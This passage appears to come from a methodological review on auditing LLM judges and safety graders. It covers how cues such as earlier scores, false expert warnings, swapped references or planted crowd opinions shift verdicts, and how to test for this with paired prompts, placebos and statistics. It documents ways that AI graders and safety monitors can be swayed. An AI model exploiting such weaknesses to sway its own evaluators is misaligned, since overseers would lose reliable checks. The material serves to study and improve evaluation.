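Averaging the two scores halves the variance if the reviewers' errors are unrelated (c = 0), but doesn't reduce it if the second reviewer copies the first (c = 1). An appeal is different because the first score is supposed to stand unless the second reviewer finds a good reason to overturn it.

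An example in *Grounded but Not Immune* would be a failure under either rule. An AI judge with database access checked whether another system had moved 200 rows of data correctly. It confirmed that all 200 had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the prompt contained a false warning from an "expert" pre-screener, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows, which gave it reason to reject the warning, but it scored the work 0.70 and failed it.

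### Graders that ignore what they should use

The opposite failure is to keep a verdict when the context should change it. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in 13 models that judged whether user requests were safe, including three built for safety work. One dataset contained 194 English requests that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, around the end of many of the models' training data. For instance, "Learn Chinese" had become a taunt implying that underperforming athletes might soon have to play in China. Another dataset had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, about half of which needed local knowledge.

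Each judge saw the requests with no explanation, with the correct explanation of the unfamiliar term, and with an explanation that belonged to a different request. Alloula and colleagues defined a judge's sensitivity as the share of verdicts that changed when they added an explanation:

```
sensitivity  =  (1/N) × Σ 1{ f(x + c | s) ≠ f(x | s) }

N = number of requests        x = the request
c = the explanation           s = the safety policy
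f = the judge's verdict       1{...} = 1 if true, 0 if false
```

On the new slang and events, the correct explanations raised the average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when judges catch more unsafe requests and flag fewer safe ones.) The correct explanations did not consistently help on the multilingual requests, where the judges kept over 70% of their verdicts whatever the explanation.

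An unchanged verdict can be correct here because the explanation never alters whether a request is safe. A judge that already interpreted the slang correctly did not need to change its verdict, so the sensitivity figure has no ideal value. More worryingly, the judges that reacted most to correct explanations also tended to react most to mismatched ones. Mismatched explanations caused no notable drop in F1, but changes in opposite directions could have offset each other.

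A second experiment is stronger evidence because it changed the safety policy, which determined how many verdicts should change. Under one new policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information on a sensitive subject was unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their verdicts, but they changed only about 5%. They also did about as well with no policy as with the ordinary one, which suggests that they had been applying a standard learned in training.

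Most of the judges could follow instructions, scoring above 95% under an absurd policy in which only ball sports were unsafe. When Alloula and colleagues removed the word "safety" and asked for "category 1" or "category 2" under the same definitions, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. But when the judges also saw responses to the multilingual requests, the relabelling cut balanced accuracy under the stricter policy from 68.4% to 49.4%, about what guessing would achieve.

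These results seem to clash with those in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026). Weng, Feng and Xie switched five judges from a strict policy to a lenient one, and between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. But the lenient policy covered the same risks and only raised the bar for a violation, and the sample contained many borderline cases. Getting a judge to be more lenient is probably much easier than getting it to treat a whole forbidden subject as harmless.

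Ordinary factual grading can go wrong in the same way. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to grade the candidate against the reference. They then replaced the reference with a wrong answer. Each question produced four combinations:

| | Candidate matches the original reference | Candidate matches the swapped reference |
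|---|---|---|
| Original reference shown | Correct | Incorrect |
| Swapped reference shown | Incorrect | Correct |

Swapping the reference therefore reverses the correct verdict on every candidate. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The worst errors came when judges rejected a candidate that plainly agreed with the swapped reference. The accuracy gap nearly vanished when the swapped reference was an answer the judge believed, which shows that the judges could do the task.

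Some of this tendency to override the reference might be useful in practice, since real reference answers contain mistakes and a random replacement can be absurd. With plausible wrong answers, GPT-4o's largest drop was 22.0 points. Judges also followed the reference more readily on questions about fast-changing facts, where an up-to-date reference is most likely to contradict what a model learned in training. Still, a judge told to grade against the reference should not substitute its own answer.

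Giving GPT-4o a more direct instruction reduced its 48.7-point gap to 34.1, but asking it for step-by-step reasoning raised the gap to 66.2. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and a reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost far less than the standard version. Lee and colleagues' own results therefore suggest that the problem is not a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, although they describe it as one.

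A model's beliefs can also distort a verdict when the prompt contains no reference. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (Zahraei, Wang et al., 2026) had models rate the persuasiveness of arguments from a dataset of 27,756. In one example, "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" got 1 out of 7 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" got 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither sentence offers any argument. All 15 models favoured claims they agreed with, with average gaps of up to 3.4 points, and telling them to judge the rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed did not remove the preference. Of the model explanations analysed for bare assertions with high scores, 88% mentioned that evidence was missing.

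To test whether the effect could be explained by true claims being more persuasive, the researchers trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising Dr Soriel Anvik, a fictional person about whom there is no truth to know. The model's ratings of favourable statements about Anvik rose by about 1.2 points on average. One of the larger rises was for "Soriel Anvik is smart", which went from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents lowered the ratings. The effect also extends to context that a judge should use. In a fact-checking task, when the supplied document supported a claim the model had learned to reject, Gemma-2-9b overrode the document in 90% of cases, compared with 19% for OLMo-3-7B.

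Other graders miss relevant context because of their design. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested guardrails on 24 scenarios in which a normally safe action had become harmful, such as waiting while malware encrypts a file server. Standard guardrails that check the action caught none of them, while a checker that also checked the system's state caught all 24.

### Why an audit needs both kinds of item

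Putting the two failures together gives four possible outcomes:

| | Verdict changed | Verdict did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **Context is irrelevant under the rule** | Leakage | Correct |
| **Context is relevant and changes the correct verdict** | Correct, if it changed to the right verdict | Underuse |

A leakage test covers only the top row, so the grader that gives every answer a 7 would pass. A grader that changed its verdict after every edit would likewise pass a test of the bottom row that counted only changes. Chen and colleagues prove that a grader's score in one row puts no limit on its score in the other. Averaging the two scores doesn't help, because both of these useless graders would get 50%.

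A test of seven real judges shows how misleading the top row can be. Chen and colleagues asked the judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence, then made small edits. Some edits changed only the formatting, word order or tone. Others made the claim broader or more certain, for instance by deleting "may". They set each judge's cut-off so that the judge kept at least 90% of its verdicts after the harmless edits.

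| Judge | Verdicts kept after harmless edits | Verdicts changed after edits that should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.3% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 56.1% |
| Average of all seven | 94.5% | 31.9% |

A leakage test alone would have ranked Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7 Flash joint first, although they were the two judges least able to detect a real change. The exact percentages depend on the cut-offs, and changing these would improve the results in one column but worsen those in the other.

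The context must change the correct verdict for every item in the bottom row. This includes the swapped references but excludes the slang explanations. Where possible, the same cue should appear in both rows. For example, under the "true when written" rule, a tester can put the same date labels on questions about prime ministers and questions about boiling points. A grader that always ignores dates will get the prime minister questions wrong, and one that reacts to any date will get the boiling point questions wrong.

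Weng and colleagues tested safety judges this way by varying the policy. GPT-5.6-sol changed no more verdicts when they reworded the policy without altering its meaning than when they reran the identical prompt. When they relaxed the policy, it changed 59% of its verdicts, all from unsafe to safe. A judge that ignored the policy would have done just as well on the rewording, but would have changed almost no verdicts when the policy was relaxed.

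## Building the test: paired prompts and controls

With only two versions of a prompt, one with the cue and one without, a tester can't tell whether a verdict changed because of what the cue means, because the prompt got longer, or because the grader is a little random. A sound test needs extra versions to separate these. The procedure, in order, is:

1. Sample items from real use, including borderline ones.
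2. Choose the cues.
3. Write several wordings of each cue.
4. Freeze the answers and the rest of the prompt.
5. Build the versions of each prompt.
6. Shuffle the order of the calls.
7. Run them all on the same model version with the same settings.
8. Extract the verdicts without knowing which version produced them.

### Sampling the items

Test items should come from the grader's real workload and include borderline ones, such as answers near the pass mark or pairs of nearly equal quality. Most cues reverse verdicts mainly when the decision is close.

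A grader is also least stable on close calls when the prompts stay the same. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 benchmark prompts, then repeated the run with identical prompts at temperature 0. The outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. It changed on 43.4% of the prompts that a separate run had scored as ties, but on about 5% of those with a clear winner.

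The tester should pick borderline items using a separate run from the one that serves as the control. Otherwise, some items will look borderline only by chance, and their scores will drift away from the border in the next run, with or without a cue. A sample rich in borderline items also overstates how often a cue affects grades in daily use, so the tester should record how common such items are in the real workload and weight the results accordingly.

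In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose the 50 questions whose answers a GPT-4o judge had scored highest, typically 9 or 10 out of 10. Scores that high can hardly rise, so the experiment could detect cues that lower scores but not cues that raise them. Altered answers generally scored lower, and they concluded from this that leading judges are robust, but that conclusion rests partly on their choice of questions.

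### Finding cues

The best place to start is the pipeline's logs. A tester can take a few hundred prompts exactly as the grader received them and list everything besides the grading rule, the query and the answer. Fields that differ from item to item deserve the most attention, because they can bias the grader toward some answers over others.

Published lists are the next source of cues. Gao and colleagues define 11 kinds, including padding, emotional tone, cited authorities, appeals to majority opinion and irrelevant detail. Such lists save time but include only cues that someone has already thought of.

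Automated search can go further. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, used one model to look for biases in another. The search starts from seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is better. Each round has four steps:

1. A large "teacher" model rewrites each worse answer to appeal to one of the known biases, for instance by making it longer.
2. The model under test picks the better answer and explains why. Where it picks wrongly, the program asks it to explain further.
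3. The teacher uses these explanations to propose new biases and merges any duplicates.
4. For each new candidate, the teacher rewrites the worse answers in a second dataset of 620 pairs. The candidate joins the list if the tested model then makes more errors than on the original pairs.

After at most four rounds, the search confirmed between 14 biases (for Qwen3-8B) and 48 (for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B). The rewriting raised the error rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points across seven models. Lai and colleagues checked that the teacher had rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The share of "worse" answers that matched the correct one rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%.

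However, the threshold for adding a bias to the list was too low. A bias called "moral licensing" qualified for Qwen3-8B by raising its error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%. That difference is two or three pairs out of 620, and the error rate on the unaltered pairs varied by just as much between rounds. The rule also counts any effect of the rewriting itself as an effect of the bias. On a different dataset, rewriting raised two models' error rates by about 21 points on average, but by only 2 points after Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length. They take those 2 points as evidence that length is not the main cause. The cutting may have removed some of the biased passages, but it seems more likely that length caused much of the increase.

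A search like this therefore produces a list of candidate biases, which the tester still has to check on fresh items with proper controls. A shorter list may be easier to follow up. *RewardExplainer* (2026) started from 50 response pairs scored by a reward model and ended with six candidates. BiasScope alters the answers, but many cues sit elsewhere in the prompt. The same loop could presumably generate metadata lines or retrieved passages instead.

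### Wording the cues and freezing the rest

Testing one wording of a cue shows only how judges respond to that wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the grading requests given to 25 judges and found that, on all four tasks, their verdicts agreed less across wordings than across repeats of the same wording. The effect of a cue can be just as sensitive to phrasing, so each cue needs several versions, such as "Earlier score: 4/10", "A previous reviewer gave this answer 4 out of 10" and whatever format the pipeline uses. The cue's position should also match the pipeline. *The Silent Judge* (2025), for example, inserted its cues after both candidate answers, so the judge read them last.

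The tester then saves the answers once and reuses the same text in every version. The rest of the prompt also has to stay fixed, because changes that seem harmless can move scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) became interested in this when they added one example of a 4-point answer to a judge's prompt and the scores of unrelated answers shifted. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, they held the answers constant and changed how the prompt presented a five-point scale, listing the scores from 5 down to 1 or replacing the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals. In another version, they added a reference answer marked as worth 5 points. The table gives the percentage of scores that changed on one dataset of 2,780 responses.

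| Judge | Scale listed from 5 to 1 | Letter grades | Roman numerals | 5-point reference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 18 | 17 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29 | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46 | 31 | 33 | 36 |
| Mistral Small | 31 | 25 | 22 | 35 |

A good reference answer is useful information, and adding one generally brought the scores closer to those of human raters, so the last column is not evidence of leakage. Reference answers worth 1 to 4 points are more worrying, because DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the answer being graded a score similar to the reference answer's.

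The other columns probably overstate the effect of the formatting, because Li and colleagues did not compare the changes with identical reruns. They set the temperature to 0, but Yorke's reruns at that temperature still changed 21.2% of outcomes. Yorke used a different model and task, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a good part of GPT-4o's 17% could be noise. The changes were also small, mostly a single point.

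### Five versions of one item

Suppose the grading rule asks for an independent second opinion, so an earlier reviewer's score is irrelevant. The tester wants to know whether a low earlier score lowers the new one. Here is one complete item:

```
THE SAME IN ALL FIVE VERSIONS
  Rule:    Give an independent score from 1 to 10
           for accuracy and clarity.
  Query:   Why are there two high tides a day?
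  Answer:  The Moon pulls harder on the near side of the
           Earth than on the far side, so the oceans
           bulge on both.

THE LINE BETWEEN THE RULE AND THE QUERY
  1  Control            (no line)
  2  Identical rerun    (no line)
  3  Placebo text       Page number: 4/10
  4  Cue                Earlier score: 4/10
  5  Opposite cue       Earlier score: 9/10
```

| Comparison | What differs | What it isolates |
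|---|---|---|
| Control and identical rerun | Nothing | The grader's randomness |
| Control and placebo text | An extra line | The effect of adding text |
| Placebo text and cue | What the line means | The effect of presenting the 4 as an earlier score |
| Cue and opposite cue | The number in the line | The effect of a low earlier score rather than a high one |

Randomness affects every comparison in the table, so a difference counts as leakage only if it is larger than reruns would produce. In one experiment, Yorke added a sentence describing the task as coding assistance, which was untrue for the 247 prompts about mathematics. Outcomes changed on 23.3% of all prompts, but identical reruns changed 21.2% of outcomes without the sentence and 17.7% with it, which leaves an excess of only 3.8 points. That excess came mostly from the mathematics prompts, so some of it was probably leakage.

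The rerun rate varies between versions of the prompt, so each version needs its own rerun, not just the control. Across Yorke's eight versions of the instructions, the rate ranged from 2.0% to 21.2%. It also varies between graders. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs on one benchmark, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark.

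The design includes placebo text because reruns don't measure the effect of a trivial change to the prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed 14.1%. They also re-examined a study of how patients' gender and writing style affect medical advice from two Llama models. Of 24 effects, 14 were larger than the models' ordinary randomness, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

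These models were answering medical questions, not grading, but graders face the same problem. Yang and colleagues' re-examination used only 100 patient descriptions, so an effect may still exist even if it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the meaning, which makes the comparison stricter than it should be.

Placebo text should match the cue in length, because changing more of the text can change more of a model's answers. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the words in a description, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers to one question, and when they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. A cue that replaces words in the prompt can be compared with a paraphrase that changes about as many words, and a cue that adds a line can be compared with another line of similar length.

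The placebo's content also determines which effects the test counts as leakage. "Page number: 4/10" contains the same digits as the cue, so comparing the two excludes any effect of simply seeing a 4. To count that effect as leakage, a tester needs a placebo without numbers, such as "File format: text".

A placebo can also be too persuasive. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) used a similar design, with true, swapped and placebo labels on fixed texts. The placebo was a badge that sounded credible but carried no information. With an ordinary judging prompt, practically all the movement in verdicts was in the badge's direction for three of the five small models tested, though the measure does not capture the size of the movement. A badge like that is another cue, so subtracting its effect would hide some of the leakage.

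The opposite cue has almost the same form as the cue, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the cue's content better than any other comparison. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, a version with the same revision label but a passing score would have shown whether the low number mattered. But this comparison can't replace the others. If the grader becomes stricter whenever it sees an earlier score, regardless of its value, 4/10 and 9/10 will lower the new score equally and the difference between them will be zero.

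### A positive control

A grader that gives nearly everything an 8 would also score all five versions the same. A positive control exposes this by making a real change in quality that the grader should detect. For the tides item, the tester can keep the control prompt and change the answer to "The Moon pulls equally hard on the near and far sides of the Earth, so the oceans bulge on both." The score should fall because the bulges actually come from the difference in pull between the two sides.

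Most current judges pass an easy version of this test. When Gao and colleagues put factual errors into good answers, GPT-5.1's average score fell from 9.20 to 3.38 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.96 to 3.22. Drops of almost 6 points show that the graders detect serious errors, but not that the test could detect a half-point effect. A better positive control is about as subtle as the leakage the tester wants to rule out. Another option is to shorten the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cut answers to about 40% of their length and also tested padded answers, to separate a preference for content from a preference for length.

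Testers should not use the grader's own scores to decide which altered answers to keep. Gao and colleagues describe keeping an altered answer only if their GPT-4o judge still gave it at least 9, and otherwise asking for a better one. A filter like that removes the cases in which the alteration lowers the score, which are the ones the test is looking for. (The filter is also hard to reconcile with their results, since the GPT-4o judge gave the answers with factual errors an average of only 4.00.)

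### Running the test and reading the verdicts

A company may update a model or its servers partway through a test. If the tester runs all the control prompts on Monday and all the cued ones on Thursday, an update in between will look like an effect of the cue. The tester can prevent this by shuffling all the prompts into one queue, or by finishing quickly on a dated model version. Yorke completed all 17 runs of the main experiment in one day. In pairwise tests, each pair should also appear in both orders.

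How many times to run each prompt depends on the purpose. *The Coin Flip Judge? (2026)* found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. That many runs make sense when the individual verdict matters. For an average over many items, a few runs per item are usually enough, and the remaining runs are better used on more items.

A program may fail to extract the verdict from many of the grader's outputs. Ayyagari asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "A", "B" or "tie" in ordinary text, and about 24% of the outputs did not contain a verdict the program could read. Ayyagari then switched to structured output, which restricts the model to a fixed set of fields and values. By comparison, Yorke's program failed on only 4 of 17,000 outputs.

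Parsing failures do the most damage when they are more common in one version than another. Suppose a cue makes the grader write longer explanations, and the program then misses more verdicts. Dropping those items changes the sample, while recording them as ties makes the cue seem to produce ties. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists both parsing and this fallback behaviour among the things an audit of a judge should record. The tester should report the number of failures for each version.

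Changing the output format to avoid failures can change the verdicts. When Yorke asked for the verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Every version of the test prompt should therefore use the deployed grader's output format.

A person will still need to read some outputs. That person should see them in random order under code numbers, with the cue removed wherever the grader quoted it, and should apply rules written before the run.

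### When the cue changes the answer too

Keeping the answers fixed is easy when they already exist. It is harder in a system with several steps, where the same cue may reach both the model that writes the answer and the grader. For example, a rejected answer may go back to the model with its low score attached, and the grader may then see that score beside the revision. If the revision gets a different score, the answer, the grading or both may have changed.

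Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, separated the two effects for systems in which AI agents read each other's answers. They took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and had four open models answer them in one to three sentences. Each model then answered again, either with no new information or after seeing replies from six named people, whom the researchers had invented. The six were all right, all wrong or evenly split. Judges rated each final answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, once "blind" (without the six replies) and once "informed" (with them). In simplified form, the total change splits into two parts:

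```
informed(B) − blind(A)  =  [ blind(B) − blind(A) ]  +  [ informed(B) − blind(B) ]
                             change in the answer       change in the grading

A = the answer written without the replies
B = the answer written after seeing them
```

The replies clearly changed the answers. Guerra and colleagues used a separate model to estimate the probability that an answer supported the wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the average probability was 14.2% without replies, 9.0% when all six replies were right and 32.6% when all six were wrong. After six wrong replies, it was 25.5% when none had a title and 39.7% when one had a title such as "team leader".

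The replies also changed the ratings of identical answers, but not in the same direction for every judge. Guerra and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each judge, which is positive if correct replies raised its ratings and wrong replies lowered them, and negative if the reverse happened. On TruthfulQA it was +0.64 for Mistral-7B, −0.33 for Gemma-2-9B, −0.17 for GPT-5.4-mini and −0.10 for GPT-4o. For Qwen2.5-7B it was about zero on TruthfulQA but positive on the other two benchmarks. An average over all the judges would have hidden much of this variation.

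The coefficient contrasts correct replies with wrong ones, much like comparing a cue with its opposite, so the effect of simply adding text should largely cancel out. It does not measure whether a judge favored answers that agreed with the six people, because it doesn't account for that agreement. Not every shift is leakage, either. If a judge can't otherwise determine the answer to a question, six people agreeing on one is some evidence, and a rule that requires only truthfulness doesn't clearly forbid using it. But two systems' scores are not comparable if the discussion is included in the judge's prompt for one system and not the other.

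Guerra and colleagues also ran a positive control, in which the four open models rated answers known to be right or wrong. With the correct answer in the prompt, the judges gave 97.5% of the right answers a 4 or 5, and their average ratings of right and wrong answers differed by 3.30 points. Without it, those figures fell to 73.3% and 1.59 points. Checking an answer against a reference is easier, but the judges in the main experiment had no reference, so their ratings were only a rough guide to truthfulness even without anyone else's opinion in the prompt.

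## Measuring how large the effect is

A paired test produces two verdicts for every item, one with the cue and one without. The differences can be summarised in several reasonable ways, which can give conflicting results. A cue may reverse many verdicts without changing the average, or lower the average without changing any decision to accept or reject.

### Four measures

```
flip rate             =  items whose verdict differs / all items
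net shift             =  average score with the cue − average without it
Cohen's d             =  net shift / √( (s₁² + s₀²) / 2 )
change in acceptance  =  share accepted with the cue − share without it

s₁, s₀ = standard deviations of the scores with and without the cue
```

With a pass/fail grader, the net shift in the pass rate is the change in acceptance. If the grader gives scores instead, acceptance means reaching a pass mark, and the net shift in scores can differ a lot from the change in acceptance.

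| Measure | What it hides |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | The direction and size of the changes, and how many verdicts a plain rerun would have changed |
| Net shift | Changes in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Cohen's d | The size of the shift in points, and its dependence on how much the scores vary |
| Change in acceptance | Every change that does not cross the pass mark |

Changes in individual verdicts often cancel out in the overall score. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to put accuracy first, the outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only 0.49 points out of 100. This was not leakage, because new criteria are a legitimate reason to change a verdict. However, a cue that favours some answers and penalises others would produce the same pattern. Random changes can also largely cancel out. Two identical runs disagreed on 105 prompts, with 56 changes favouring one model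 and 49 favouring the other.

Cohen's d allows comparisons between graders that use different scales because it divides the difference in mean scores by the spread of the scores. But if the test answers are all of similar quality, the spread is small, which makes d larger. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, also warns that language models often vary less than people do, which can make their effect sizes artificially large. The convention that 0.5 is a medium effect is therefore a poor guide here.

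Researchers also define flip rates differently, so published figures may not be directly comparable. Ayyagari counts the share of pairs of runs that disagree, while *The Coin Flip Judge?* counts the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. For a grader that passes an answer in 40 of 50 runs, the first method gives 33% and the second gives 20%. A leakage test also compares one run with another, so the share of disagreeing pairs is the right comparison for it.

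Some recent judges are fairly stable by either definition. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports running Claude Opus 4.8 eight times on each of 774 cases. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so two runs would disagree in fewer than 5% of cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester gives a pass/fail grader 400 different answers, with and without a low earlier score in the prompt. (The numbers are invented.)

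| | Pass with the cue | Fail with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass without the cue** | 284 | 26 |
| **Fail without the cue** | 10 | 80 |

The flip rate is 36 out of 400, or 9%. The pass rate falls from 77.5% to 73.5%, a net shift of −4 points.

```
b = 26 (pass to fail)     c = 10 (fail to pass)     n = 400

net shift       =  (c − b) / n                      =  −4.0 points
standard error  =  √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n    =   1.49 points
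95% interval    =  −4.0 ± 1.96 × 1.49               =  −6.9 to −1.1

McNemar's test  =  (b − c)² / (b + c)  =  16² / 36  =  7.1   (p = 0.008)
```

McNemar's test leaves out the 364 answers whose verdict stayed the same and checks whether the other verdicts changed more often in one direction. If the cue had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 26 to 10 would occur about 1% of the time. With a couple of dozen flips or fewer, calculating the coin-toss probability exactly is safer than using the formula.

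The grader's randomness adds flips in both directions, so it widens the interval around the net shift but doesn't bias it. The flip rate does need a correction. Suppose that identical reruns change 5% of verdicts without the cue and 7% with it:

```
excess flip rate  =  flip rate − average of the two rerun rates
                  =  9% − 6%  =  3 points
```

So about two-thirds of the flips would probably have happened without any cue. Only the remaining 3 points are evidence of leakage. The tester can calculate a confidence interval for them as Yorke did, by repeatedly resampling whole items and keeping each item's runs together.

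With pass/fail verdicts from independent runs, an excess of 3 points means that the cue typically changed an answer's chance of passing by about 17 percentage points. This is because the excess equals the average squared change in that chance, and the square root of 0.03 is about 0.17. A cue that lowered every answer's chance by 10 points would produce an excess of just 1 point. A tester needs both the excess and the net shift, because the net shift would easily reveal that cue but could miss one that helps half the answers and hurts the other half.

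The algebra is correct only if we subtract the average of the two rerun rates. In one of Yorke's comparisons, GPT-4.1's rerun rate was 21.2% when it gave its usual reasoned verdict and 5.6% when it gave the verdict alone. Subtracting the average gave an excess of 28.2 points. Subtracting only the first rate would have given 20.5, and subtracting only the second would have given 36.0.

A very noisy grader can also look resistant to cues, because its verdicts already disagree so often that a cue can't add much disagreement. *JudgeSense* therefore excluded from its main analysis any result where the grader agreed with itself on less than 90% of items.

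### Why repeated calls are not independent evidence

McNemar's test requires one pair of verdicts from each of many answers. A tester with only 20 answers could grade each one 100 times with each version of the prompt and collect 2,000 pairs, but those pairs would contain much less information than pairs from 2,000 different answers.

```
effective sample size  =  n × k / ( 1 + (k − 1) × ρ )

n = items     k = runs per item
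ρ = correlation between two observations of the same item

20 × 100 / ( 1 + 99 × 0.5 )  =  about 40
```

With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 observations carry about as much information as 40 independent ones, and more runs could not raise that number above 40. Treating all 2,000 as independent would make the reported interval about seven times too narrow. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication and likens it to counting one person who reads 40 sentences as 40 people.

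*The Coin Flip Judge?* found that this correlation for repeated scores was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. At those values, 2,000 scores give about as much information as 35 and 26 independent scores, respectively. A paired test depends instead on the correlation between repeated differences, which is lower when the cue affects all items similarly. In the worked example, it is 0.32. Running each version of the 400 prompts five times would cut the standard error from 1.49 to 1.00 points. Using the same number of calls to score 2,000 different answers would cut it to 0.66.

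The simplest sound analysis is to average each item's runs in each condition, take one difference per item, and compute the confidence interval from those differences. If items come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, the unit of analysis is the group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired and grouped data, and Lin, citing that paper, reports that ignoring groups can make standard errors at least three times too small.

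Repeated calls do count in full if the tester cares only about those 20 answers. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. A leakage test of a deployed grader is nearly always about the wider population, because the grader will go on to score new answers.

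Graders also come in groups, such as models from the same vendor. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from only eight vendors, and one vendor supplied seven of them. The loss of agreement from rewording was clearly larger than the study's threshold of 2 percentage points on all four tasks when the analysis treated the judges as independent, but on only two when it grouped them by vendor. Lin advises studies with fewer than five models to describe the results for those models and not generalise to others.

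### The prior-score experiment

When Kapetanovic and colleagues tested the effect of a random failing score from an earlier round, they computed their intervals over texts instead of calls. They used 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each task, with a target quality of "competent but not exceptional", and screened the answers by hand. They compared three versions of the prompt, one with no metadata, one with only the revision label, and one with the revision label, attempt number and earlier score.

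Eight judges graded every version 100 times at each of four temperatures. The 192,000 calls returned 185,271 valid scores. The researchers calculated the intervals by averaging the runs for each text and then resampling the texts 10,000 times within the four categories. The table compares full metadata with no metadata.

| Judge | Net shift (0–5 scale) | 95% interval | d | Acceptance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
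| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
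| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Ranking the judges by d makes GPT-4.1 look more affected than Claude, although Claude's scores and acceptance rate both fell further. The published figures imply a standard deviation of roughly 1.6 points for Claude's scores and 0.6 for GPT-4.1's, so the same shift in points produces a much smaller d for Claude.

Llama-3.2-3B had the largest d, but its acceptance rate fell by only 3 points, presumably because most of the scores that fell stayed on the same side of the pass mark. Gemma's scores fell by much less, but its acceptance rate fell by more. Llama-3.2-3B's d is also based on incomplete data, since 27% of its sets of three scores had at least one missing.

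An effect can be detectable without being important, as with Llama-3.3-70B. The interval for its shift excludes zero, but the shift is a fortieth of a point and acceptance did not detectably change. Llama-3.1-8B's rise of 4.2 points was also within the uncertainty.

Kapetanovic and colleagues computed the intervals over texts. If they had treated Claude's 8,000 scores per version as independent, Claude's interval would have been roughly −0.76 to −0.66. The interval in the table is about nine times as wide because the metadata lowered the marks of some texts far more than others. This wider interval is still based on 20 texts that one model wrote, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of answer.

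The average shift across judges was only −0.05 for code review, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other categories. Temperature made no clear difference. Good answers score close to 5 and have more room to fall than to rise, but lower scores also tended to fall. In the 60 combinations of judge and text with an average between 3 and 4.5 before any metadata was added, 50 of the shifts were downward, with a mean of −0.23.

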